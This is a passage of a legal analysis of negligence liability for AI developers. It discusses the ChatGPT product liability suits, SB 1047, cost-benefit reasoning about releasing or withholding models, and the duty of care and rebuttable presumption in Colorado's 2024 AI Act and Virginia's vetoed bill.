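On February 3, 2026, a California judge ordered that *Raine* be coordinated with at least eight other suits, now called the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. That suit includes a negligence claim. OpenAI had argued that a state case about the same deaths should go first. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful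 death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), Seeborg thought the two cases differed significantly because failure to warn depends on which risks a company knew about, and a company may know more about the risk of self-harm than the risk to others, or the reverse. Neither order addressed which precautions OpenAI owed its users.

### Whether a statutory duty added anything

Some companies feared that SB 1047 would create a new liability. Supporters of the bill replied, for example in the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, that it only clarified existing tort law.

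Some evidence suggests that the industry needed the clarification. Geistfeld recalled a conference that Carnegie and RAND hosted in Palo Alto after ChatGPT came out. The hosts worried that AI companies were assuming nothing would bind them until Congress legislated. Tort scholars told the companies that they were "subject to tort liability right now", and some industry attendees then said they would welcome a more detailed account of what the law required.

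Courts could also provide the clarification, without a legislature. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that American attempts to make software developers liable by statute have mostly failed, but that no general law exempts them either. On that view, courts can extend ordinary tort law to software as suitable cases arrive, as in the Garcia ruling.

That argument is weaker when a criminal uses the model than when the model itself does the damage, because courts may find that developers have no duty to prevent misuse. Ramakrishnan quotes an example about car dealers from the American Law Institute's restatement of tort law, an influential summary of the case law. A dealer can foresee that some buyers will drive badly, yet courts have held that dealers have no duty to find out whether their customers have valid licenses. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has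 similarly argued that liability should apply only to specific AI applications, not to the underlying models.

Ramakrishnan considers it indefensible to exempt developers from all liability for misuse, but accepts that courts may have to narrow the duty in many settings. A developer sued over a terrorist's use of its model would therefore have a real chance of winning before anyone examined its precautions. SB 1047 would have removed that chance in suits by the attorney general. Since most of the disasters the bill's sponsors talked about involve misuse, supporters who called the duty a restatement of existing law understated its effect.

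Zvi noted that, under the bill, a court reviewing a catastrophe would also have had the developer's safety protocol and risk assessment as evidence. Ordinarily, a plaintiff has to obtain such documents through litigation, if they exist.

### What to compare a developer with

In most trades, a jury learns what care involves by hearing what competent practitioners do. But only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and they are racing each other. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices can weaken the others' incentives to be careful. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that these companies' practices are often very hard for outsiders to see, so a plaintiff may struggle to find out what the custom is, let alone show that it is too lax.

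Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that the ordinary standard would require everyone who builds models, from unpaid hobbyists to paid experts, to know the techniques that a reasonably prudent modeler knows. They would not have to use cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. For example, if a laboratory publishes a new test in March for hidden hacking skills, a competitor that releases a model in April without running the test is probably not negligent. If the test proves effective and the competitor is still ignoring it two years later, the competitor probably is negligent.

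Choi doubts that a single standard of reasonableness would work well, because such a standard depends on consensus about good practice. Software engineers have argued for decades about what reasonable development looks like, and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer than another. Choi sees some hope in AI, where a small community of developers uses fairly similar methods. Official standards have not helped much yet. The AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment" and states that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure the risks.

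Choi therefore suggests that the standard for doctors and lawyers might suit AI developers better. A doctor who follows an established school of medical practice has taken due care even if other doctors strongly disagree with that school. In AI, this rule would let different approaches develop. Experts would have to testify about what developers actually do, and courts could still punish practices that everyone recognizes as unacceptable. Choi would like somebody to compile a list of the worst AI development practices, as the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to do for cybersecurity.

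A great many doctors set the customs by which any one of them is judged. There are very few frontier AI developers, so an established school of AI practice could turn out to be one company's habits. Deference makes sense when experts disagree about which of two testing methods is better, but much less sense when the question is how large a risk a company may impose on people who never bought its product.

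Sources differ on Choi's position. Ramakrishnan lists Choi's longer article, *AI Malpractice* (2024), among proposals for a professional standard, but according to a review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Choi prefers strict liability in the near term.

Published safety protocols could make the comparison easier. Geistfeld thinks that state disclosure laws will let courts see what different laboratories are trying, and that courts could build the better practices into liability rules, creating a race to the top. If three developers pay outside biologists to test their models and a fourth does not, a plaintiff harmed by the fourth company's model can ask its executives why they didn't. The plaintiff can make the same comparison even if only one developer takes the precaution, as long as it is affordable and effective.

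Liability also gives companies a reason to learn and publish less about the dangers of their models, because an internal report that identifies a danger can become the plaintiff's best evidence. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society relies on developers to discover what their models can do. He concludes that the government or neutral experts need the power to check that companies are investigating properly. A court could treat a failure to investigate as careless in itself, but it would first have to learn of the failure.

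Jurors can judge some misbehavior without considering the industry's practices. Geistfeld suggests holding an AI agent that deals with people online to the standard of a reasonable person in the same position. If a company's AI leasing agent forges a reference letter, jurors can see that something went wrong without understanding how the model works. Ramakrishnan's proposed rule on malfunctions would let a plaintiff in such a case reach the jury without further proof of carelessness. The rule could define a malfunction as conduct that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it, conduct that violates clear public expectations of safety, or conduct that goes against the developer's own instructions. The human comparison doesn't help with a decision that has no human equivalent, such as how many months to spend testing whether a model can design a pathogen.

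Courts may eventually base their standard of reasonable care on the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved the project in October 2024. Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are drafting it with advisers who include Choi and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage for now, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

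Geistfeld said that one section of the draft applies the obligation of reasonable care to anyone who distributes, provides or releases an AI model or system. The American Law Institute scheduled a meeting of the project's advisers for June 26, 2026, to discuss a draft that it shares only with members and participants. Geistfeld expects the project to take at least a decade, but thinks courts will start citing preliminary drafts well before then.

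### Strangers who misuse or alter a model

A developer has a strong defense if it could not have foreseen what others did with its model. AI companies have weakened that defense with their own warnings. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of its models had reached that point, as Ramakrishnan notes. After such a report, a company would struggle to convince a jury that it could not have foreseen biological misuse.

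Choi explains that a developer does not have to foresee the exact manner of an injury as long as its general nature was foreseeable, and that courts have sometimes treated hijacking as a foreseeable form of attack. Choi is not persuaded by the argument that an unpredictable model is an independent actor that breaks the link between the developer and the injury, because the developer released an unstable system without proper controls. A 2025 California law, AB 316, now bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense.

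The best argument for developers is that a foreseeability test excludes almost no harms when a product can be used for almost anything. The maker of a model that only reads X-rays can list the likely misuses on a page, but Ramakrishnan observes that the maker of a general-purpose model faces a vast range of them, which makes them hard to guard against and hard to insure. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model makes sending e-mail far more efficient and so helps a criminal spread malicious software to many more computers. It would be odd to call the developer careless for that, even though anybody could have predicted that some customers would send harmful e-mail.

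Foreseeability is also flexible. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. In the e-mail case, it would be more honest to say that the misuse was foreseeable but that no sensible precaution would have prevented it without spoiling the product for everyone else. But if a model can design a pathogen, refusing a small set of requests would affect ordinary users very little and could prevent an enormous loss.

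A specific warning changes what reasonable care requires of a developer. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, claiming that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI said that it had suspended his account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. This early order did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent. But blocking a single known user takes little effort, so a company that ignored a credible warning of this kind would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

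A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot block anyone from using the model. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 guide for developers and policymakers, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, builds on it in distinguishing this kind of release from access through the developer's servers. Anyone with the weights and modest technical skill can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive such tampering but have not succeeded. The developer may also learn what the model can do only after release, when other people find better ways of drawing out its abilities and the copies can no longer be recalled.

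Choi thinks that developers have a stronger argument when somebody else has retrained the model and it behaves quite differently from the original. The strength of that argument depends largely on what the retraining did. If someone spends a weekend removing a model's refusals and then gets attack instructions that the original had been trained to withhold, the developer supplied the dangerous ability and could easily have predicted that somebody would unlock it. If a biotechnology company instead spends a year training the same model on its private laboratory records, and the altered model can do things the original never could, the original developer has a much better case for saying that the new abilities were not its doing.

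Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion for careless partners. If a university obtains a model's weights and negligently fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases, a misdiagnosed patient may have a good claim against the university. The developer should not have to pay unless it had some reason to think the university would be careless.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to exercise reasonable care almost entirely before release. It should at least test a copy with the refusals removed, because that is the version a criminal will use. SB 1047 required testing to account for dangerous modifications for the same reason.

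Competitors' releases can also affect a developer's liability. If an equally capable model was already free to download, the attacker could probably have used that one instead, and the plaintiff might lose on causation. This argument is uncomfortable because the first company to release a model with a dangerous ability makes it legally safer for every later company to do the same.

Publishing weights also has benefits. Ramakrishnan mentions that it lets independent researchers study how models work and makes a few large companies less dominant. A court weighing the burden of keeping weights private would have to include the loss of these benefits.

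### When care means not releasing a model

Developers already withhold models sometimes. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities and gave it first to selected organizations, including ones responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI has restricted access to powerful models in a similar way. As Geistfeld explains Anthropic's reasoning, a model that can find weaknesses in a power grid's software helps attackers, but it also helps the grid's engineers, who can repair the software if they get the model first.

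Whether the law would ever require such restraint depends on Hand's comparison of the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it removes. Suppose a company has built a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Somebody might use it to shut down electricity and payment networks, causing $200 billion in damage. The company has four choices.

The developer can publish the weights immediately. It can give the model to network operators six months before publishing, which costs $5 million and halves the chance of disaster because the operators will have repaired the worst flaws. It can keep the weights private and offer monitored access on its own servers, which costs $50 million, mostly in lost benefits to researchers and small businesses, and cuts the risk by 90 percent. Or it can withhold the model from everyone, which eliminates the risk but gives up $200 million in benefits.

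The table shows the cost of each choice's precaution plus the remaining expected loss, in millions of dollars. The left column gives the chance of disaster if the company publishes immediately. The lowest total in each row is in bold.

| Chance of disaster | Publish now | Network operators first | Monitored access only | Withhold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100,000 | **2** | 6 | 50.2 | 200 |
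| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | **15** | 52 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 105 | **70** | 200 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 1,005 | 250 | **200** |

If the chance of a $200 billion loss is 1 in 1,000, for example, the expected loss from publishing is $200 million. Monitored access would cost $50 million and reduce the expected loss to a tenth of that, $20 million, for a total of $70 million. Withholding the model would cost another $150 million to remove the remaining $20 million of expected loss, so reasonable care does not require it.

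The right choice is different in each row. Publishing immediately is reasonable if the chance is below about 1 in 20,000. Between that and about 1 in 1,800, the company should let the network operators go first. Between 1 in 1,800 and about 1 in 130, it should keep the weights private, and above that it should not release the model at all. Different figures would move these boundaries, and the size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the attack would do only $500 million of damage, which is the threshold in SB 1047, publishing immediately would be the cheapest choice in all four rows.

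Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack to within a factor of ten. At trial, the plaintiff's expert might say 1 in 100 and the company's expert 1 in 100,000. Suppose that the jurors think the company's expert is somewhat more believable and put the odds at 60 to 40. If they simply adopt the likelier figure, they will conclude that the company was entitled to publish. If they weigh both figures, the chance of disaster comes out at about 1 in 250, and publishing was plainly careless:

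0.6 × 1/100,000 + 0.4 × 1/100 ≈ 0.004

Weighing both is better, because a 40 percent chance that a product is very dangerous is itself a serious danger. But civil juries are used to deciding which side's account is more likely to be true, and a developer's lawyers would encourage them to think that way. Hand's formula doesn't specify which approach to use.

The same numbers show why investigation is such a large part of care. Suppose the company considers the two estimates equally likely before release. Its best choice is then monitored access, with an expected total of about $150 million. If it could find out which estimate was right, it would either publish, at a total of $2 million, or withhold, at a total of $200 million. The average is $101 million, so perfect information would be worth about $49 million. Real tests are far from perfect, but a company that declined to spend $3 million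 on a good one would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

All this is hard for judges and juries to decide, and some scholars prefer a rule that wouldn't require them to. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues for strict liability, comparing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Under such a rule, the company would estimate the risk itself and pay for any harm it caused, so the court would not have to decide whether the probability of harm had been 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

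Ramakrishnan objects that under strict liability, a developer would bear all the costs of a release while receiving only part of the benefits. In the 1 in 1,000 row, monitored access gives the public and the company together $150 million more in benefits than withholding does, and leaves $20 million of expected loss. If the company's own share of those benefits is only $15 million, its expected liability exceeds what it gains from release, so the public loses a model whose benefits outweigh its expected harm. Under negligence, the company could release the model with monitoring and would not owe damages for the remaining risk.

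Weil answers that governments should subsidize the kinds of AI development that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because a general subsidy would leave the company with the same reason to disable each risky feature, and a subsidy for particular features would take more expertise than any government is likely to have. Existing law is also an obstacle. Courts have generally refused to apply the dynamite rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them, and under the latest restatement the rule cannot cover an activity in common usage. A legislature could override both limits, but SB 1047 did not try to.

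Weil's case is strongest for a few extreme abilities, where honest estimates vary so widely that a jury could defend almost any verdict. Even for those abilities, neither rule would fully deter developers, because a $200 billion disaster would bankrupt most of them.

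## Colorado's 2024 AI Act: a duty with a rebuttable presumption

Colorado applied the duty of care to discrimination by software against people who apply for a job, a loan or an apartment, a more everyday harm than the catastrophes in SB 1047. Senate Bill 24-205 passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024. The legislature delayed the Act and then repealed its duty of care in 2026 before any court had applied it, so the text is the main evidence of how the duty would have worked, as with SB 1047.

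### Who owed the duty

The Act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision about a Colorado resident or were a substantial factor in one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines consequential decisions as those about education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The Act applied even if the system only made a recommendation, as long as that recommendation could change the outcome, so having a manager approve the software's ranking did not exempt an employer. Spreadsheets and spam filters were not covered unless somebody used them to make such decisions.

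The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which the use of an AI system resulted in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavored people because of age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition included impact, it covered software that applied the same rule to everyone but produced lopsided results. The treatment or impact also had to be unlawful, meaning that some other law prohibited it. Companies could still test their own systems for bias or widen an applicant pool to increase diversity.

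From February 1, 2026, developers and deployers each had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer's duty, unlike a deployer's, covered only risks arising from the "intended and contracted uses" of its system.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* describes the duty of reasonable care as functionally a negligence standard. But the Act applied that standard to harms that negligence law seldom covers, since a rejected job applicant has usually suffered only economic loss. Colorado's sponsors therefore could not have argued, as supporters of SB 1047 could, that their bill mostly restated an existing duty.

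Because the duty covered risks as well as results, the attorney general could have sued over a carelessly built hiring tool before it rejected anyone. A discriminatory result would not by itself have proved a breach.

### The steps that earned the presumption

In a suit by the attorney general, the court would have presumed that a company used reasonable care if the company had complied with the section of the Act that applied to it and with any further rules the attorney general had made. These were the main steps:

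| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work | None listed | Run a risk management program; assess each system's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification; review each system every year for discrimination |
| Documents for other companies | Describe the training data, the foreseeable risks, how it tested for and reduced bias, and how to use and monitor the system; supply what deployers need for impact assessments | None listed |
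| Notices to individuals | None listed in this section | Tell people about the system before it helps decide their case; after an adverse decision, give reasons, a chance to correct data and an appeal |
| Public statement | List its high-risk systems and explain how it manages discrimination risks | The same, plus details of the information it collects |
| Notice to the attorney general | Within 90 days of learning that a system has caused, or probably caused, discrimination, with the same notice to known deployers | Within 90 days of discovering that a system has caused discrimination |

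Developers could withhold trade secrets from the documents and notices. An appeal had to include human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal was against the person's interests, such as when the delay might endanger them.

The Colorado General Assembly's final version of the bill exempted some small deployers from the risk program, the impact assessment and the public statement. The exemption applied if a deployer had fewer than 50 full-time employees, did not train the system on its own data, used it as the developer intended, and passed on any impact assessment the developer provided. Exempt deployers still owed reasonable care, but they could probably have gained the presumption that they had met that duty by giving only the remaining notices.

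### What the general duty added to the list

Every step in the table was compulsory. A company that skipped one committed an unfair trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection law, however careful it had otherwise been, and the attorney general could win that case without relying on the general duty. The duty therefore mattered mostly against companies that had taken every step, which were the companies the presumption protected.

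The duty of reasonable care went beyond the developer's list of requirements because it required adequate testing for bias and action on the results. The list did not require a developer to test thoroughly for bias or to fix the bias it found. It did require the developer to document how it had evaluated its system, which assumes some evaluation, but an accurate description of a weak test could have met that requirement.

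The list and the duty overlapped more for deployers. A deployer's risk program had to reduce risks as well as record them, and it had to be "reasonable" in light of the company's size, the sensitivity of its data and recognized guidance such as the risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The presumption therefore added little, because a deployer had to show that its program was reasonable before a court would presume that it had used reasonable care.

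The wording is also circular. The presumption applied to a developer that "complied with this section", but the section's first sentence imposes the duty of care. Read literally, the condition would have required a developer to prove that it used reasonable care to earn a presumption that it had. A court would surely have read the condition as covering only the listed steps. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill as introduced supports that reading, because it ties the presumption to "specified provisions".

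A developer that missed any step lost the presumption. Suppose a developer substantially modified its system and updated its public statement after 100 days, when the limit was 90. It could no longer rely on the presumption in a suit about biased training data, even though the late update was unrelated to the bias. The attorney general would still have had to prove carelessness, however, because losing the presumption did not create an opposite presumption like the one negligence per se gives plaintiffs in California.

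### How a rebuttable presumption works in court

Courts commonly presume that a properly addressed and stamped letter reached its addressee once it was mailed. Suppose a landlord has to prove that a tenant received a notice. To rely on this presumption, the landlord must first prove that somebody properly addressed, stamped and mailed the letter. If the tenant offers no evidence in reply, the court must find that the letter arrived.

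If the tenant testifies that no letter came, the outcome depends on which burden the presumption shifts. If it shifts only the burden of producing evidence, the tenant has to offer enough evidence for a reasonable juror to believe that no letter came. The testimony does that, so the presumption no longer applies. The landlord must then convince the jury that the letter arrived, though the jury can still count the mailing as evidence.

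The burden of persuasion is the obligation to convince the jury. If the presumption shifts this burden, the tenant has to convince the jury that the letter probably never came. If the jurors find both stories equally likely, the landlord wins if the burden of persuasion has shifted, but loses if only the burden of producing evidence has.

Under Colorado Rule of Evidence 301, a presumption in a civil case shifts only the burden of producing evidence unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise. The Act called its presumption rebuttable but did not specify its effect, so a court would probably have applied this default.

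For this Act, though, the choice hardly matters. The presumption about letters helps the landlord, who would otherwise have to prove receipt. But the attorney general, as the plaintiff in a suit under the Act, would ordinarily have had to prove a lack of reasonable care even without a presumption that the company was careful. If the court had shifted the burden of persuasion, the state would still have needed to show only that carelessness was more likely than not, like any other plaintiff.

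The presumption might still have helped companies. Jurors can sometimes infer carelessness from a bad enough result. With the presumption in place, a judge could have required evidence about the company's conduct, such as a test it should have run, and dismissed a suit based only on statistics about outcomes. The presumption might also have discouraged the attorney general from suing companies whose paperwork was in order.

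The Act gave some banks stronger protection than a rebuttable presumption. It treated a bank as being "in full compliance" if regulators examined it under guidance at least as strict as the Act and that guidance required the bank to audit its systems and reduce discrimination. A qualifying bank would not have had to argue about whether it had used reasonable care. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the Act's approach favored companies that wanted regulatory certainty. The Act gave companies a clear list of tasks, but completing the list would not have settled whether they had used reasonable care, because the presumption could be rebutted.

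### A hiring tool that screened out older applicants

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications, and Colorado employers use it on 600 applicants under 40 and 400 who are 40 or older. It recommends interviews for half of the younger group and a fifth of the older group. The company trained the software on records of successful hires, most of them recent graduates, and it gives lower scores to people with older degrees.

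The company completed all its paperwork. Its documentation warned that software trained on past hires might disadvantage older applicants and advised employers to monitor the results. It accurately described tests for bias by race and sex. The company never tested for bias by age and did not claim to have done so.

The attorney general would first have had to show that the age gap was the kind of impact that another law forbids. That would not have been easy, because federal law lets employers defend an age gap by showing they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot sue over unintended effects. The discussion below assumes that the attorney general could rely on state law and made this showing.

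The company would then prove it had taken every listed step, and the court would presume it had used reasonable care. If the attorney general had only the interview figures, the company would have a fair chance of winning. But suppose an expert testified that a two-week, $10,000 test on old applications would have revealed the gap, and that deleting graduation dates would have closed most of it. That testimony would be enough to rebut the presumption. The judge or jury would then weigh the evidence as in any negligence case. Hand's comparison of costs and risks would favor the attorney general, because the precaution was cheap and hundreds of people stood to lose interviews. The company could answer that its competitors did not test for age bias either, but under the ordinary rule on industry custom, that would be evidence of reasonable care, not a defense.

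The documentation would have earned the company the presumption, but the warning in it would also have helped the other side by proving that the company had foreseen the risk it did not test for. The Future of Privacy Forum expected compliance documents to be used as evidence in this way, both in suits under the Act and in separate discrimination claims.

Leaving the warning out would have been worse for the company. Developers had to disclose reasonably foreseeable risks, so if the attorney general could show that the age bias was foreseeable, the omission was itself a violation and the company lost its presumption. If the bias was not foreseeable, the company had no duty to guard against it. The presumption could therefore have mattered mainly when a developer had disclosed a risk and the parties disagreed about whether it had done enough to reduce that risk.

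The employers also owed a duty. An annual review of their hiring data should have revealed the gap, and an employer that discovered the software had caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general. If the employer also sent the software company a credible report, that company had 90 days to notify the attorney general and every other customer it knew of.

### The defense for companies that found and fixed a violation

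The Act also contained an affirmative defense, which a company could use even if it had broken the law. The company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, an internal review, or adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It also had to prove that it was "otherwise in compliance" with a recognized framework for managing AI risks.

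The defense could have given companies much more protection than the presumption. A company that proved the defense would have defeated the attorney general's claim, whether the violation was a missing impact assessment or a failure to take care. Suppose the company in the hiring example ran an age test on its own initiative in March, found the gap, removed the graduation dates and sent its customers a corrected version in April. If it also followed a suitable framework, the state could not have penalized it for the earlier carelessness.

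The framework condition was demanding, though. A company relying on NIST's framework also had to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organization. A company could instead use another recognized framework at least as strict as the Act, or one the attorney general had designated. An auditor can certify a company under the ISO standard, but NIST's framework is voluntary guidance that leaves many choices to the user, so it's hard to say what would have proved compliance with it.

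The Act also did not define "cure". Correcting the software would help future applicants but not the older people it had already rejected. A court might have read "cure" to require the company to ask its customers to reconsider those applications. However, an earlier draft expressly required evidence that the company had mitigated the harm, and the legislature removed that requirement, which counts against that reading.

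### The attorney general's powers

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. It gave individuals no right to sue and barred them from basing a suit under any other law on a violation, so a rejected applicant probably could not have used a violation to prove negligence. Applicants kept whatever claims they already had under discrimination law. A company could not use the presumption or the cure defense against those claims, because both applied only in suits by the attorney general.

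The attorney general could require developers to submit their documentation, and deployers their impact assessments, within 90 days, and could review these records for compliance.

The Act also let the attorney general write rules on the documents, notices, risk programs, presumption and cure defense. This could have become the Act's most important power. If a rule had required makers of hiring software to test for age bias, the company in the hiring example would have violated a specific requirement and lost the presumption, with no need to debate what a reasonable developer does. The general duty would have governed only questions the rules did not cover.

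The attorney general would have set the conditions for the presumption and also sued the companies that claimed it. That looks a little awkward, but companies would have known the conditions in advance. The greater risk was that the attorney general would write no rules, because the Act allowed rules but did not require them.

### What the amendments changed

The duty and the presumption were in the bill from the start. Amendments narrowed the developer's duty and reduced the number of officials who could enforce it. The table compares the enacted text with two Colorado General Assembly amendments, the *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, drafted for the Judiciary Committee, and the later *Senate Floor Amendment*.

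| | Judiciary Committee draft | Senate floor draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty covers risks from | Any use | Intended and contracted uses | Intended and contracted uses |
| Who could sue | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Chance to fix a violation before a suit | 60 days, if the prosecutor thought it warranted | None | None |
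| What the defense required, besides following a framework | Discover the violation, cure it within 60 days, notify the prosecutor and show mitigation of any harm | Discover the violation | Discover and cure the violation |
| Presumption also depended on the attorney general's rules | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duties began | October 1, 2025 | February 1, 2026 | February 1, 2026 |

Read literally, the floor draft would have excused a company that discovered its own violation and did nothing about it. The enacted text fixed this by adding the words "and cures".

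Once district attorneys had no role in enforcement, companies no longer had to worry that each one would interpret reasonable care differently. But enforcement then depended on the priorities and budget of a single office.

The limit to "intended and contracted uses" protected developers when customers used a system in unplanned ways. If an employer bought software to rank job applicants and then used it to choose whom to lay off, the employer owed a duty of care for the layoffs and the developer probably did not. The phrase is less clear for a developer that gives its system away. Such a developer may have an intended use but no contract, and if a use had to be both intended *and* contracted, it would have owed no duty of care. The legislature is unlikely to have wanted this, because the Act expressly covered systems that a developer "gives" to others.

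The enacted text still required developers to tell deployers about foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, whereas the floor draft had required them to describe only the intended uses. A developer might therefore have had to warn customers against using its hiring software for layoffs, even though it had no duty to make the software safe for that purpose.

### Polis's objection about intent

Polis signed the bill "with reservations" and asked industry leaders and others to "fine tune" it before it took effect (Bloomberg Government, *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024). In his signing statement, he complained of a "complex compliance regime" (quoted by the law firm Seyfarth, 2024) and objected to the duty itself. He wrote that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, but that this bill departed from that practice by "regulating the results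 of AI system use, regardless of intent", and he urged legislators to reexamine the idea (quoted in Route Fifty, *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, 2024). The Colorado Sun (2024) also contrasted the Act with existing laws against intentional discrimination.

Polis was right that intent was irrelevant under the Act, as it is in any negligence case, but his account of existing law is incomplete. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, federal employment law has prohibited some practices that exclude a protected group and that the job does not require, even when the employer does not intend to discriminate. The Act's definition covered only "unlawful" impacts, so where existing law prohibited only intentional discrimination, an unintended effect would not have counted.

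The Act's duty of care penalized carelessness, which falls between intending a result and merely causing it. A developer that had tested its software well and corrected the problems it found would have complied, even if the software later turned out to disadvantage older applicants.

A narrower version of the objection is more persuasive. Discrimination law mostly regulates employers, lenders and landlords, who make the decisions. The Act would have made software companies answer to the state for carelessly creating a risk that their customers would discriminate, even if neither intended any discrimination. This extended the law, and Polis could fairly call it new. The extension is still defensible, because the company that trains a hiring tool is often the only one able to find the bias before anybody uses it.

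The sponsors defended the law without addressing the point about intent. In a June 4 press release, *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (Manny for Colorado, 2024), Senate sponsor Robert Rodriguez praised the Act for ensuring that companies use AI responsibly. Nine days later, Rodriguez, Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser signed an open letter promising to revise the law (State of Colorado, 2024). They affirmed that discrimination is illegal and that businesses should answer for it, but did not mention intent.

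The three instead proposed narrowing the definition of AI systems, concentrating on developers rather than small companies that use their software, and replacing "proactive disclosure" with investigations by the attorney general after the fact. That last change would have removed many of the steps that earned companies the presumption. If the duty of care had stayed in place, companies would have had less paperwork, but also less evidence of care to show the attorney general.

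## The spread and retreat of Colorado's standard, 2025 to 2026

Legislators in other states copied Colorado's law even as Colorado's leaders were promising to revise it. Bills in Virginia, Texas and Connecticut originally included a duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and presumed that companies had met it if they completed a list of steps. None of the three states enacted the duty, and in May 2026 Colorado's legislature voted to abolish its own.

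### Virginia's version and its veto

Virginia came closest to adopting Colorado's standard. The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), or HB 2094, would have required developers and deployers to "use a reasonable duty of care" against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The phrase is garbled, since a company owes a duty and uses care, but a court would surely have read it as the ordinary reasonable-care standard. As in Colorado, a developer's duty covered only intended and contracted uses, and a company that complied with its section of the bill gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in a suit by the attorney general.

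Virginia's bill would have made the presumption of reasonable care easier to earn. If a system conformed to NIST's voluntary risk framework or another recognized one, courts would have presumed that it met the bill's related requirements. Meeting those requirements would in turn have given the company the presumption of care. Because NIST's framework is so flexible, the attorney general would often have struggled to show that a company had departed from it.

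The bill also covered fewer systems. Software counted as high-risk only if its output was the "principal basis" for a decision, meaning that nobody had reviewed the output or given it meaningful consideration. An employer could probably have avoided the bill's requirements by having a recruiter look over the software's ranking before rejecting anyone, whereas in Colorado a manager's approval made no difference. The bill listed access to employment among the decisions it covered, but its definition of "consumer" left out people acting in an employment context, so a court might have concluded that job applicants had no protection.

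Virginia's cure defense was stricter than Colorado's in one respect. A company had to fix the violation within 45 days of discovering it and give the attorney general evidence that it had mitigated any harm, so correcting the software without helping the people it had already rejected would not have been enough. The fines were small, at up to $1,000 for an ordinary violation and $10,000 for a willful one, plus the state's legal costs.

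Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025. He argued that Virginia already had laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel, that a "rigid framework" could not keep up with a fast-moving industry, and that the bill would fall hardest on startups without large legal departments (Governor of Virginia, *Governor's Veto*, 2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had made a similar case in a letter urging the veto. It said that nobody had properly analyzed how the bill's liability and impact assessments would affect smaller businesses, and that legislators should rely on existing laws first.

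The point about small firms was fair, because Colorado excused some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from most of the paperwork and Virginia's bill had no such exemption. The criticism that the bill was rigid applies to its list of required documents. It does not apply to the duty of care, which Youngkin did not mention, because that duty changes as good practice changes.

Consumer advocates also welcomed the veto. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that loopholes and exemptions would have made the bill almost meaningless in practice. The House sustained the veto on April 2, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2094* (2025).

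### Texas: from reasonable care to intent

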